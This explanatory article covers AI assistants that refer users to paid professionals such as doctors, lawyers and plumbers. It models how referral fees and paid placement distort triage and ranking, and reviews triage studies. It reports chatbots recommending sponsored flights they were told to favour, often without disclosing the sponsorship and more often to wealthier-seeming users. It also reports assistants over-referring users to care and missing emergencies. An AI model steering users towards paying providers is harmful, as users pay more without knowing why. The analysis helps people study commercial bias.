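# How AI Assistants Should Refer Users to Professionals Who Pay for Placement

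## How assistants came to refer users to paying professionals

An AI assistant makes a referral when it sends a user to a human professional, such as a doctor, lawyer, therapist, financial adviser or plumber. Directories, brokers and call centres have long made such referrals, often paid for by the professional. During 2026, general-purpose chatbots began to handle the whole process, in which they can discuss the user's problem, suggest a kind of professional, search for one and make the appointment. The provider is the professional or firm to which the user is referred. An intermediary is any party between the user and the provider that influences which provider the user reaches. Here, the intermediaries are the assistant and the company running it.

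For example, a user might write that a rash on her forearm has itched for two weeks. The assistant suggests a dermatologist, asks for her postcode and insurance plan, shows her three with appointments available that week, and books the one she picks for Thursday morning. She pays nothing for the booking, but the dermatologist may well pay for it.

The assistant takes four steps in that short exchange. First, it decides whether to refer the user at all, since it could have suggested a cream from the pharmacy or a call to her family doctor. Second, it assembles a candidate set, the providers it can choose from, which here are nearby dermatologists who take her insurance and whose calendars the assistant can reach. Third, it ranks them. Fourth, it presents three names, one of them at the top, with a line describing each and perhaps a label on any provider that paid for its position. The user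 sees only this presentation, so she can't tell whether a good dermatologist was left out of the candidate set.

### How money enters

Money can reach each of these steps, and the form of the payment determines what the intermediary gains from.

| Form of payment | What the money is for | Step it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per booking | The provider pays when a new client books | Deciding whether to refer |
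| Fee per lead | The provider pays for an enquiry or contact details, even if no work follows | Deciding whether to refer |
| Paid placement | The provider pays for a position in a list or answer | Ranking |
| Revenue share | A booking platform passes part of its fee to the assistant's company | Deciding whether to refer, and which platform to search |
| Common ownership | The assistant's company also owns the provider and keeps what the user spends there | Assembling the candidate set |
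| Network closed to non-payers | The provider pays, or agrees to pay, in order to appear at all | Assembling the candidate set |
| Advertisement beside the answer | The provider pays for a labelled space outside the answer | Presenting the choice |

Fees per booking and per lead are both referral fees. If all the dermatologists an intermediary might suggest pay the same flat fee, it earns the same whichever one the user picks, but nothing if she buys a cream instead. A flat fee therefore gives the intermediary an incentive to refer her but doesn't affect how it ranks the dermatologists. When fees differ, the incentive extends to the choice of professional. Zocdoc, an American marketplace for medical appointments, charges doctors an amount that varies by specialty and location, so an intermediary that shares in the fee could earn more by suggesting one kind of specialist than another for the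 same rash.

### Where payment acts in the software

A chatbot consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, and payment can influence it at several points, including training. If a developer rewards the model for answers that end in a booking, the model will suggest bookings more often, and this preference will not be written down anywhere.

Paid placement can also enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model and users normally don't see. An operator is a company that deploys an AI model in its own product, such as a clinic chain that builds an assistant for patients on another company's model. A one-sentence instruction to suggest partner clinics first can change the ranking in every conversation, and the operator can add or remove it in a minute.

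Ranking code is older than chatbots and works the same way here as on a shopping site. A conventional program scores the candidates on distance, availability and price, and a developer can also factor in the fee each provider pays for placement. The model then receives the sorted list but not the formula used to sort it.

Much of the referral business now runs through outside tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, an outside company runs a server that gives the model a list of functions, each with a description and the inputs it needs. The model writes a request for one of them, such as a search for dermatologists near a postcode. The assistant's software sends the request to the server and adds the reply to the text the model uses to write its answer. Whoever runs the server therefore decides which candidates the model sees, and often their order. If the server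 returns twenty dermatologists without marking the four who bought their positions, even a model with no commercial instructions could pass the paid placement on to the user as its own advice.

A separate system selects the advertisement and displays it beside the answer, and the model need not receive any information about who bought the space.

### From health questions to booked appointments

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about their health are inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reports that 26% of patients have done so at least once, based on a survey of 1,186 American adults and 1,000 providers that Censuswide conducted for Zocdoc in February 2026. Yet Zocdoc's review of 2025 reported that one in three Americans used tools like ChatGPT for healthcare advice every week, and one in ten did so daily. The share who have ever asked cannot be smaller than the share who ask weekly, so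 the two surveys must have counted different things, or one of them is inaccurate. Rock Health's *One in three consumers is using AI for health questions* also gives a headline figure of a third. A quarter to a third of American adults seems a fair estimate, though Zocdoc's figures call for caution because it sells the appointments that such questions lead to.

Doctors appear to accept patients using AI to work out what kind of provider to see. In a note to practices, Zocdoc reports that 62% of the providers it surveyed thought patients should do this. That leaves much of the decision about whether to refer a patient, and to whom, to the assistant.

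Chatbots could recommend a professional but had no way to book the appointment. Zocdoc's founder and chief executive, Oliver Kharraz (2026), points out in *will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that an AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can recommend a dermatologist from what it finds on the open web. It cannot use the open web to confirm that the doctor takes the patient's insurance and has an opening on Thursday at 10:15, or to book the visit. Zocdoc had spent nearly twenty years connecting to doctors' calendars and insurance lists. An assistant's company could build the same connections itself or use Zocdoc's, and with them Zocdoc's list of doctors.

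Google was the first large chatbot company to connect to Zocdoc. Fred Pennic (2026) reported in *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini* that Zocdoc appointments became bookable in the Gemini app on August 12, 2026. Adult users in the United States can search more than 200,000 providers and book inside the chat, and doctors already on Zocdoc appear automatically. According to EMARKETER's *Gemini brings agentic healthcare booking to users with Zocdoc integration*, most leading AI companies launched consumer health tools in 2026, but Gemini stood out because it could book appointments, and its rivals might now have to build or rent something similar. HIT Consultant reported that Zocdoc appointments also became available through Yelp Assistant, the review site's chatbot.

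In October, Zocdoc opened its booking platform to outside AI agents in general. An agent must register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before it books or cancels (Jill Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). On December 3, Zocdoc (2026) announced an integration with Muse, Meta's assistant. Muse connects to Zocdoc's MCP server and, for some insurers, can also check how much of the yearly deductible a patient still has to pay (Fred Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse*).

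All the growth figures come from Zocdoc itself. In October the company said agent *traffic* had risen nearly thirtyfold since July, and Kharraz wrote that it had doubled about every ten days since early September. In December the company claimed that *bookings* by AI agents had also doubled about every twelve days since early September, and that Muse had brought in more of them than any other agent since early October, two months before the announcement. Doubling every twelve days from early September to early December would multiply bookings well over a hundredfold. The company did not give a starting number alongside the rate, so agent bookings could still be a small part of its business. Pennic cites an EMARKETER figure on AI's wider influence, which is that 36% of patients looking for a doctor say AI affected their choice.

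### What doctors pay Zocdoc

Zocdoc is free for patients and doesn't charge practices a subscription. Instead, a practice owes a one-time fee when a new patient books, even if the visit never takes place, because Zocdoc regards it as a marketing fee. The company may waive the fee if the patient cancels within 24 hours. Practices pay nothing for bookings by existing patients. They also pay nothing when a patient searches for a doctor by name, according to *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable Across Gemini* (Jasmine Pennic, September 2026).

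Zocdoc told practices in August that its standard booking fees also apply when people discover them while looking for care through Gemini, Google's chatbot. This was a commercial choice, since bookings through some other channels were free to doctors. Zocdoc's *Care Access Network Bookings*, an undated price guide that does not mention Gemini, lists no fee for bookings through the search engines of Google, Apple and Microsoft or through insurers' directories. It lists a fee only for new patients who came from a general search on the review sites Yelp and Healthgrades. If those terms still hold, the dermatologist pays nothing when our user with the rash finds him through Google's search engine, but pays a booking fee when she finds him through Gemini. The section on disclosure and payment covers whether American law permits such fees.

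Some of this money can go to the assistant's side. "We can also generate revenue for eligible agent partners," Kharraz writes, without naming the partners or the amount. No such share appears in Google's announcement of the Gemini connection or in Pennic's reports on Gemini and Muse, so it is unclear from them whether Google or Meta earns anything from a booking. Kharraz argues that the incentives of patients, doctors and AI platforms align. This is true for a patient who needs an appointment and cannot find one, which is a common problem. A 2023 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare, which Zocdoc cites, put the average American wait for a physician's appointment at about 31 days. But when a patient would do as well with the cream, a booking benefits Zocdoc and the doctor without benefiting her.

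Joining Zocdoc is free, although the company wrote in an older, undated explanation that healthcare providers "pay to be included". A practice can pause its spending at any time, but all its doctors are then hidden from new patients in the marketplace until it resumes. New patients searching there therefore see only doctors who have agreed to pay if they book. Zocdoc describes the pause for its own marketplace and doesn't say what happens to the same doctors in Gemini.

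Zocdoc sells paid placement as a separate product, Sponsored Results. Practices bid for the top positions in an auction, and *How does Sponsored Results work?* says the outcome depends mainly on the doctor's relevance to the search and the size of the bid. Practices pay for this on top of the booking fee. In the example in *How much does Sponsored Results cost?*, a practice that bids $60 and receives ten new patients in a month owes at most $600 for the placement. In *Sponsored Results*, Zocdoc advertises an average gain of 39% in bookings without explaining how it calculated the figure.

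Zocdoc tells patients that doctors who buy this advertising always appear at the top of relevant results, under the label "Sponsored". Zocdoc (2026) also assures them that no provider can pay to reach the top of the *organic* results, which appear below the advertisements. Both statements can be true, and on a web page the label separates the advertisements from the organic results.

A chat answer has no such fixed layout, so it matters whether Sponsored Results reach AI agents. Zocdoc describes the product as working when patients search on Zocdoc, and describes it separately from the programme for partner sites, which suggests that the advertisements stay on its own site and app. But its public explanations do not rule out that an agent's search returns sponsored doctors, or specify whether those doctors would be labelled. An assistant that condenses a results page into three names could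 easily drop the label even if the server had sent it.

Zocdoc's *Structured Information for AI Systems*, last updated in March 2026, is a fact sheet for chatbots on the company's products and policies. It states that booking is free for patients but does not mention paid placement or the fees that providers pay. An assistant that relied on it alone could not tell a user who pays for the service.

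Zocdoc says in an undated explanation that it does not recommend or refer patients to any particular provider, because patients search and choose for themselves. That is reasonable when a patient scrolls through the list herself. But an assistant that picks three doctors from the list for her has made a recommendation, and Zocdoc's disclaimer does not cover the assistant.

### Other routes to a professional

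Amazon can profit from its assistant's referrals without charging doctors a fee, because it owns a medical practice, One Medical. According to Amazon, its assistant, Health AI, answers questions about symptoms and lab results and, in the One Medical app, helps users choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care. It can then book the user's One Medical provider and renew a prescription, which the user may fill at Amazon Pharmacy. Amazon charges $29 for a telehealth visit, except under an introductory offer of up to five visits for Prime members. The company that advises users on whether to see a clinician therefore also sells the appointments and the medication. Users can also book doctors outside One Medical. Jasmine Pennic lists Amazon Health AI among the channels for booking Zocdoc's doctors.

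The same arrangement now extends to home repairs. *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Mai Lowe, 2026), Google's announcement of the Zocdoc connection, also introduced Angi and Thumbtack, two marketplaces through which Gemini users can find a home professional. A question about a leaking pipe goes through the same four steps as one about a rash. The assistant may explain how to tighten the joint or suggest a plumber, and if it suggests a plumber, it needs a source of names. The announcement leaves out what the tradespeople pay.

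In a 2025 blog post, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, raised the possibility of its own "network of licensed professionals people could reach directly through ChatGPT". It did not say how it would build the network or whether the professionals would pay to join. *ChatGPT could be your next referral source* (2025), published that October by Therapy Marketer, a newsletter on marketing for therapists, called the possibility big news for its readers and offered them tips on showing up in AI search results in the meantime.

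The idea had not visibly advanced by the following February. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a "trusted contact", a person whom an adult user names in advance and whom ChatGPT can notify when the user may need support. This is a kind of referral, but it goes to a friend or relative, and nobody pays for it. The update also mentions a Global Physicians Network, a group of doctors who advise OpenAI but whom users cannot consult. It does not mention a network of professionals for users, though this does not establish that OpenAI gave up the plan. Meanwhile, hospitals and lawyers have come to ChatGPT as advertisers, and the comparison of four standards of loyalty covers the rules for their advertisements.

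## Deciding whether the user needs a professional

Before an assistant can choose a dermatologist for the user with the rash, it has to judge whether she needs one. Clinicians call this triage, which means deciding how urgent a problem is and what kind of help, if any, it needs. The most useful honest answer may be that she should try a cream for a week instead of paying for a visit.

### A threshold for referral

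A simple rule is to refer the user when p × B exceeds c. Here p is the chance that the professional changes the outcome, B is the benefit to the user if that happens, and c is the dollar value of the money, time and trouble the visit takes. If B is $2,000 and c is $150, the user gains on average by going only when p is above 7.5%, because 7.5% of $2,000 is $150.

Now suppose that the dermatologist pays a $40 referral fee. If the assistant counts the fee as a benefit alongside the user's, it will refer the user at a lower p. If instead the assistant's company sells its own $40 skin-care programme and would lose the sale by sending her to a doctor, the assistant will refer her only at a higher p.

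| What the assistant counts | It refers when | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's benefit and cost | p × $2,000 > $150 | 7.5% |
| Also a $40 fee it earns by referring | p × $2,000 + $40 > $150 | 5.5% |
| Also $40 of revenue it loses by referring | p × $2,000 − $40 > $150 | 9.5% |

A user whose p is 6% can expect a benefit of $120 from a visit that costs her $150. An assistant that counts the placement fee refers her anyway, and she loses $30 on average. This is over-referral, which means sending a user to a paid professional when self-help, a free service or the assistant's own answer would serve as well. Under-referral happens when a user whose p is 9% would gain $30 on average from the visit, but the assistant doesn't suggest it because it would lose a sale.

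In general, a fee of f lowers the threshold by f/B. The $40 fee lowers it by 2 percentage points when $2,000 is at stake but by 10 points when $400 is, so payment distorts decisions about minor problems the most. Insurance can make this worse. If the patient pays only $30 of the bill, the fee exceeds her cost, and the intermediary does better by referring everyone, including people whom no doctor could help.

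Each user's loss is small, at most $40 in the example. But if 50,000 users were spread evenly between 5.5% and 7.5%, they would lose $1 million in total, and the intermediary would collect $2 million in fees. Even this assumes that the intermediary values the user's money as highly as its own.

The rule treats a $2,000 loss as twenty times as bad as a $100 loss, but for many people it is much worse than that. Someone without savings may sensibly pay $150 to remove a 6% risk of losing $2,000, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A referral somewhat below the threshold therefore doesn't prove that the assistant acted in its own interest.

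Emergencies pose a different problem for the rule because B becomes very large. If the benefit is worth $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.015%, and the $40 fee lowers it only to 0.011%. The fee hardly matters compared with whether the assistant recognises the emergency and sends the user to a hospital immediately, rather than to an appointment later in the week.

An assistant also rarely knows p precisely. Suppose that half of the users with a certain rash have a fever and a p of 14%, and the other half have no fever and a p of 1%. The average p is 7.5%, so referring all of them gains nothing. If the assistant asks about fever and refers only the users who have it, the average gain is $65 per user. But an intermediary that cared only about its fees would not ask, because asking halves the number of bookings.

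### How models triage health questions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short patient descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already chosen the right level for each case.

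ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) to clearly non-urgent cases, where the person could have stayed at home. Most of these responses suggested a scheduled visit, and none sent anyone to an emergency department. It recommended too much care in 95.3% of responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in 34.4% when examination or test results were included. For example, in 13 of 16 responses it told a 24-year-old with a mild three-day sore throat to see a doctor within two days, but it never did so when the description included a negative strep test. People at home seldom have such results, so the 95.3% figure is probably closer to their experience.

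ChatGPT Health also missed emergencies. In 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), it told patients who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses.

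Later work casts doubt on the emergency figure. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health answer with a single letter and told it not to ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format, 50% when they answered in free text, and 21% when they read a message in a patient's own style but had to reply with a letter. All the free-text "failures" were recommendations to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so it may still be worse than the models they used. The figure for non-urgent cases comes from the same single-letter format, so it is better evidence that ChatGPT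 Health leans towards recommending a doctor than of how often it does so.

Other tests found quite different rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 recommended too much care in 5% to 7% of responses, but too little in 8% to 22% of the high-risk cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, but their accuracy across all four levels of urgency ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%. Most of their errors must therefore have been in less urgent cases, where a commercial referral is most likely.

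The clearest evidence on how AI models advise people who don't need a professional comes from mental health. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 cases. Two of the cases, ordinary stress and grief three weeks after the death of a spouse, probably required no treatment. When the models were simply asked what they would recommend, 53.1% of responses about stress and 79.4% of those about grief advised seeing a professional. The true rates may be lower, because an automated judge counted the advice and tended to find it more often than human coders did. But when 29 of the models scored lists of possible treatments for the stress case, they ranked "no intervention" first or joint first 93% of the time. The models evidently could identify that the person needed no treatment, but still suggested a professional in about half of their responses.

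### What the recommended care costs

A referral often leads to tests and further referrals, which also belong in c. In a study for the journal *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a plan, and the researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

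Extra tests and extra referrals to specialists contributed about equally to the difference. The physician ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and every system recommended some in those visits. The difference was no smaller for systems built for medicine than for general chatbots. Instructing the systems to be cost-conscious reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The physicians could examine the patient while the systems worked from notes, which partly explains the result. A cheaper plan is not necessarily better, and some of the extra tests might have found something. But it is hard to believe that testing was worth its cost in every visit where a physician saw no need for it.

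In contrast, an Israeli study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases, according to the Hebrew article *Language models rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026). The errors clustered in cases where doctors also disagree, a pattern that *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) describes too. This finding need not conflict with the earlier one. The models in the stress case identified that no treatment was necessary, and a model may similarly identify a needless test when asked about it but still add one when writing a whole plan. If so, an assistant could reduce over-referral by separately checking whether the user needs a professional before it drafts an answer.

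### Legal questions

In legal matters, the more likely error is failing to refer a user who needs a lawyer. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 chatbot models on situations from 65 court cases about unauthorised legal practice. American law usually lets anyone give general legal information but reserves advice on a person's specific situation for lawyers. The cases concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, where bad advice can cause someone to lose a home or the right to stay in the country. Each conversation had three turns, and the researchers collected 26,910 responses.

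The models gave legal advice in 58.4% of responses, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 88.5%. The other 41.6% include both refusals and general information, so the audit gives no separate refusal rate. The models referred the user to a lawyer or a legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, or in 61.5% if only firm recommendations count. Since the advice and referral rates add up to 139.4%, at least 39% of responses both gave advice and referred the user. For many users, an answer with a referral is more helpful than either alone.

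Referral rates ranged from 96.0% for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest. In 22 of the 23 models, the rate dropped between the first turn and the second, by a median of 12.6 percentage points, and didn't recover in the third. The later turns were often requests to draft a court document or find supporting cases, when the user is about to act without a lawyer. Some of the drop may be harmless, since a model that has already suggested a lawyer doesn't need to repeat the suggestion in every answer.

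Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models give more legal advice and refer users to professionals less often. The first trend is well supported, but the second is only a possibility for now. Its p-value is 0.077, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in thirteen.

Whether a missing referral does harm depends on the quality of the chatbot's own help. Four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations and found much of the advice incomplete or misleading, and some of it dangerous. Their main complaint was that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts. For example, when homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing attorney would first have asked about the owners' finances and whether they could sell the house themselves for a higher price. Forty conversations are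 a small sample, but the complaint is consistent with the fever example, in which one question accounted for the entire gain.

### Error and commercial bias

These studies show that models misjudge who needs a professional, but none by itself is evidence of commercial bias, because none compared the same model on the same case with and without a payment. ChatGPT Health's advice about sore throats has simpler explanations than commercial bias. Its developer has more to fear from one missed illness than from many unnecessary visits, and a chatbot cannot examine the user's throat.

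A pattern that looks commercial may have an innocent cause. In the mental health audit, the models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of responses to the stress case when the question was specifically about apps, and in 6.5% when the question was open. Nothing indicates that Headspace paid for these recommendations, and Flathers and colleagues note that they could reflect how often the product appears in training data.

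Even when no provider pays them, developers can also change how often a model defers to professionals. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a document on how its models should behave, included a rule to avoid the impression of giving specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The company dropped this rule in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not account for the whole increase. A chatbot that answers more questions itself may keep more subscribers, but the audit did not examine developers' motives.

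The next section describes stronger evidence of bias, from an experiment in which models promoted a sponsored service for a task they could do themselves.

Error and bias are harder to separate in a real product, because an error can be profitable. A company that earns a fee per booking has little reason to correct an assistant that sends too many people to the doctor, even if nobody designed it to. Ordinary errors are also large enough to hide a deliberate change. A $40 fee moves the threshold in the example by 2 percentage points, and no one reading a single conversation could tell whether the assistant had estimated p at 6% or 8%.

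The record of doctors who profit from their own referrals suggests that the way providers earn money adds to the pressure. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in an article summarised by USC Schaeffer, an American health policy centre, argue that AI will probably raise total health spending in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and quality. One of their main reasons is that most American providers still earn a fee for each service. On this view, more accurate triage alone would not keep costs down.

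### Free services

The threshold compares a paid visit with no visit at all, but there is often a third option. For the user whose p is 6%, seeing the dermatologist at $150 leaves her $30 worse off on average, so an honest assistant that knows only of him tells her to stay at home. If a public clinic could treat her equally well for $20 in fares and lost time, going there would leave her $100 better off on average. An assistant whose list of providers lacks the clinic deprives her of that $100 even if it is unbiased. If it also counts the $40 fee in favor of the visit and sends her to the dermatologist, she ends up $130 worse off than if she had gone to the clinic.

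Commercial networks are likely to leave out free services. A clinic, legal aid office or crisis line that pays no booking fee brings a fee-based marketplace no revenue, and it may not have an online calendar that an assistant can access. Free services also have drawbacks, such as long waits and income limits, which should be included in c. But for someone who can't afford $150, a free service may be the only useful referral.

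An assistant can also fail to offer free help when no provider stands to gain from the omission. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a free American service. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. One described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

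The legal audit counted referrals to private lawyers and legal aid together. The 81.0% therefore does not measure how often someone facing foreclosure who could not afford a lawyer would have learned that free help existed.

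## Choosing among providers when some of them pay

Suppose the assistant has correctly decided that the user with the rash should see a dermatologist. It still has to choose one, and some dermatologists pay for placement. Steering means moving a user towards an option because it pays the intermediary, when her own interests don't call for it. A company can steer her by letting fees affect the ranking or by controlling which dermatologists are ranked.

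### Adding the fee to the score

A simple ranking rule gives each provider a score of m + λf. Here m is match quality, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the provider suits the user, f is the fee in dollars, and λ (lambda) is the weight the intermediary puts on each dollar. When λ = 0, the fee doesn't affect the ranking.

Dermatologist A has a match quality of 0.90 and pays nothing. B has 0.84 and pays $60, while C has 0.70 and pays $110.

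| λ per dollar | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner | User's loss in match quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 | A | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | B | 0.06 |
| 0.004 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.14 | C | 0.20 |

B overtakes A once λ exceeds 0.001, which is B's deficit of 0.06 divided by its $60 fee. C overtakes B above 0.0028. Between these values B stays first, but the order of A and C can change. At λ = 0.002 the order is B, C, A, which puts the best dermatologist last.

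To put these weights in dollars, suppose a full point of match quality is worth $1,000 to the user. Seeing B instead of A then costs her $60, the same amount B pays. At a λ of 0.001, a dollar of fees counts as much as a dollar of benefit to the user, and at 0.004 it counts as much as four dollars of benefit. Moving her from B to C earns the intermediary another $50 and costs her another $140.

Availability already belongs in m, so it should not be counted again through the fee. A fee could in principle indicate availability, because a dermatologist with empty appointments has more reason to pay, and the user may want to be seen this week. But counting availability twice would favour C even in a week when A has an opening too.

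### Leaving a provider out

If A is removed from the candidate set and λ is set back to 0, B wins with 0.84. The ranking now gives payment no weight, but the user still loses 0.06, as much as she lost at λ = 0.002 with A on the list. An inspector who read the system prompt and the ranking code would find no trace of payment in either, and there would be no sponsored position to label.

A network that admits only paying providers, such as Zocdoc's marketplace, produces this result automatically. If a company with such a network ranked providers at λ = 0.004 and then stopped counting fees, it would cut the user's loss from 0.20 to 0.06. The remaining 0.06 depends on which providers the network admits.

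However, a provider's absence from an answer doesn't prove that a competitor paid. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that AI search engines name popular brands more often than obscure ones, and that this tendency is equally strong with web search on or off. It apparently comes from what the model memorised in training. A large clinic chain could therefore displace a better local practice without paying for placement.

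An assistant can also narrow the list of providers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this form of commercial influence in shopping agents. If an assistant asks a user with a mild rash whether she wants an appointment this week, she will probably say yes, and a clinic with a three-week wait drops off her list, even though she might never have set that condition herself.

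### Sponsored flights

A developer who writes ranking code chooses λ, but a language model that learns about a sponsor from its system prompt has no explicit λ, so researchers can only observe what it recommends. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports these observations for 23 models from seven families, using an assistant on a flight-booking website.

Wu and colleagues named three sponsoring airlines in the system prompt, drawn at random for each trial. In one version they asked the model to prioritise displaying those airlines' flights, and in another they told it that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. They also gave the model a line suggesting the user's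 wealth, such as that the user was a neurosurgeon or worked in fast food. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, apparent wealth and whether the model worked through the problem before answering.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows how often five of them recommended it. It also includes two results from a second experiment, described below, in which the user asked to book an unsponsored flight.

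| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship when it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

These are averages across wealth and reasoning settings, and results can differ widely between settings. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned at length first, so its rate without that reasoning must have been about 56%.

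Most models made different recommendations depending on how wealthy the user seemed. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the wealthier users and 48.6% of the poorer ones. The rates were 65% and 8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 97% and 35% for DeepSeek-R1, while those for Claude 4.5 Opus differed by only 2 percentage points. Reasoning raised the rate by 17.5 points for wealthier users and lowered it by 9.0 points for poorer users, although the decrease was within the margin of error.

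Some of this gap may come from the users' reasons for travelling rather than their wealth. The wealthier users in the test wanted to attend a concert, see friends or take a holiday, while the poorer ones had an urgent problem with a landlord or had a relative who needed care. A model might reasonably treat these trips differently. But paying at least $500 more for an equivalent flight doesn't benefit a neurosurgeon any more than it benefits anyone else.

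*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a response to the experiment on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models simply followed instructions and that Wu and colleagues reduced the user's interest to the lowest price. The first objection is largely right. The results show how models behave when an operator writes one sentence about sponsors, not that ChatGPT or Grok steers users without being told to. But an operator would introduce paid placement with just such a sentence, and a model can decline, as Claude 4.5 Opus did whenever it reasoned first.

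The objection about price, that a traveller may well pay more for a favourite airline, is weaker. The sponsors were chosen at random, so the cheaper flight was just as likely as the more expensive one to be with the better airline.

More seriously, Wu and colleagues report no condition without sponsors. Their rates therefore don't exactly measure sponsored lift, the rise in a provider's chance of being recommended when it pays and nothing else changes. The lift is probably close to the reported rates, since a model would be unlikely to recommend a flight at twice the price without sponsorship.

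### The size of the commission

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website earned on a sponsored ticket, either 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this model of the choice:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights are cₛ and cₙ, the user's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. The β term measures how much the extra cost hurts the user. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. The γ term measures what the company earns, which is $135 on a $1,350 ticket at a 10% commission. Wu and colleagues divide each term by its standard deviation to put both on a common scale. They report α as a probability, the rate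 at which the model recommends the sponsored flight under average conditions.

For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, α is 33%, β is 0.81 and γ is 0.35. If the burden of the extra cost falls by one standard deviation, the predicted rate rises from 33% to about 53%. If the commission rises by one standard deviation instead, the predicted rate rises to only about 41%. For Gemini 3 Pro, α is 9%, β is 2.57 and γ is 0.01, so the same fall in burden raises the predicted rate from 9% to about 56%, while the commission makes almost no difference. The equation leaves much unexplained. McFadden's R², a measure that approaches 1 as the fit becomes perfect, is 0.10 for GPT-5.1 and 0.27 for Gemini 3 Pro.

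Most models had a γ close to zero, meaning they favoured sponsors but the size of the payment hardly affected their choices. This resembles a fixed bonus for every payer, unlike the λ rule. With a fixed bonus above 0.06, dermatologist B beats A, but C can never beat B because both receive the same bonus. If this pattern holds for professionals, a system prompt that merely names the partners would leave the user in the example 0.06 worse off, and only ranking code that counts the fees would leave her 0.20 worse off.

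The models also still recommended the sponsored flight in some cases where the user could not afford it. They did so 21.4% of the time on average when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither.

### Telling the model to favour the customer

Rewording the sponsorship sentence made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues also kept that sentence and added one of three instructions for the model: act only in the customer's best interests, act only in the website's, or weigh both equally.

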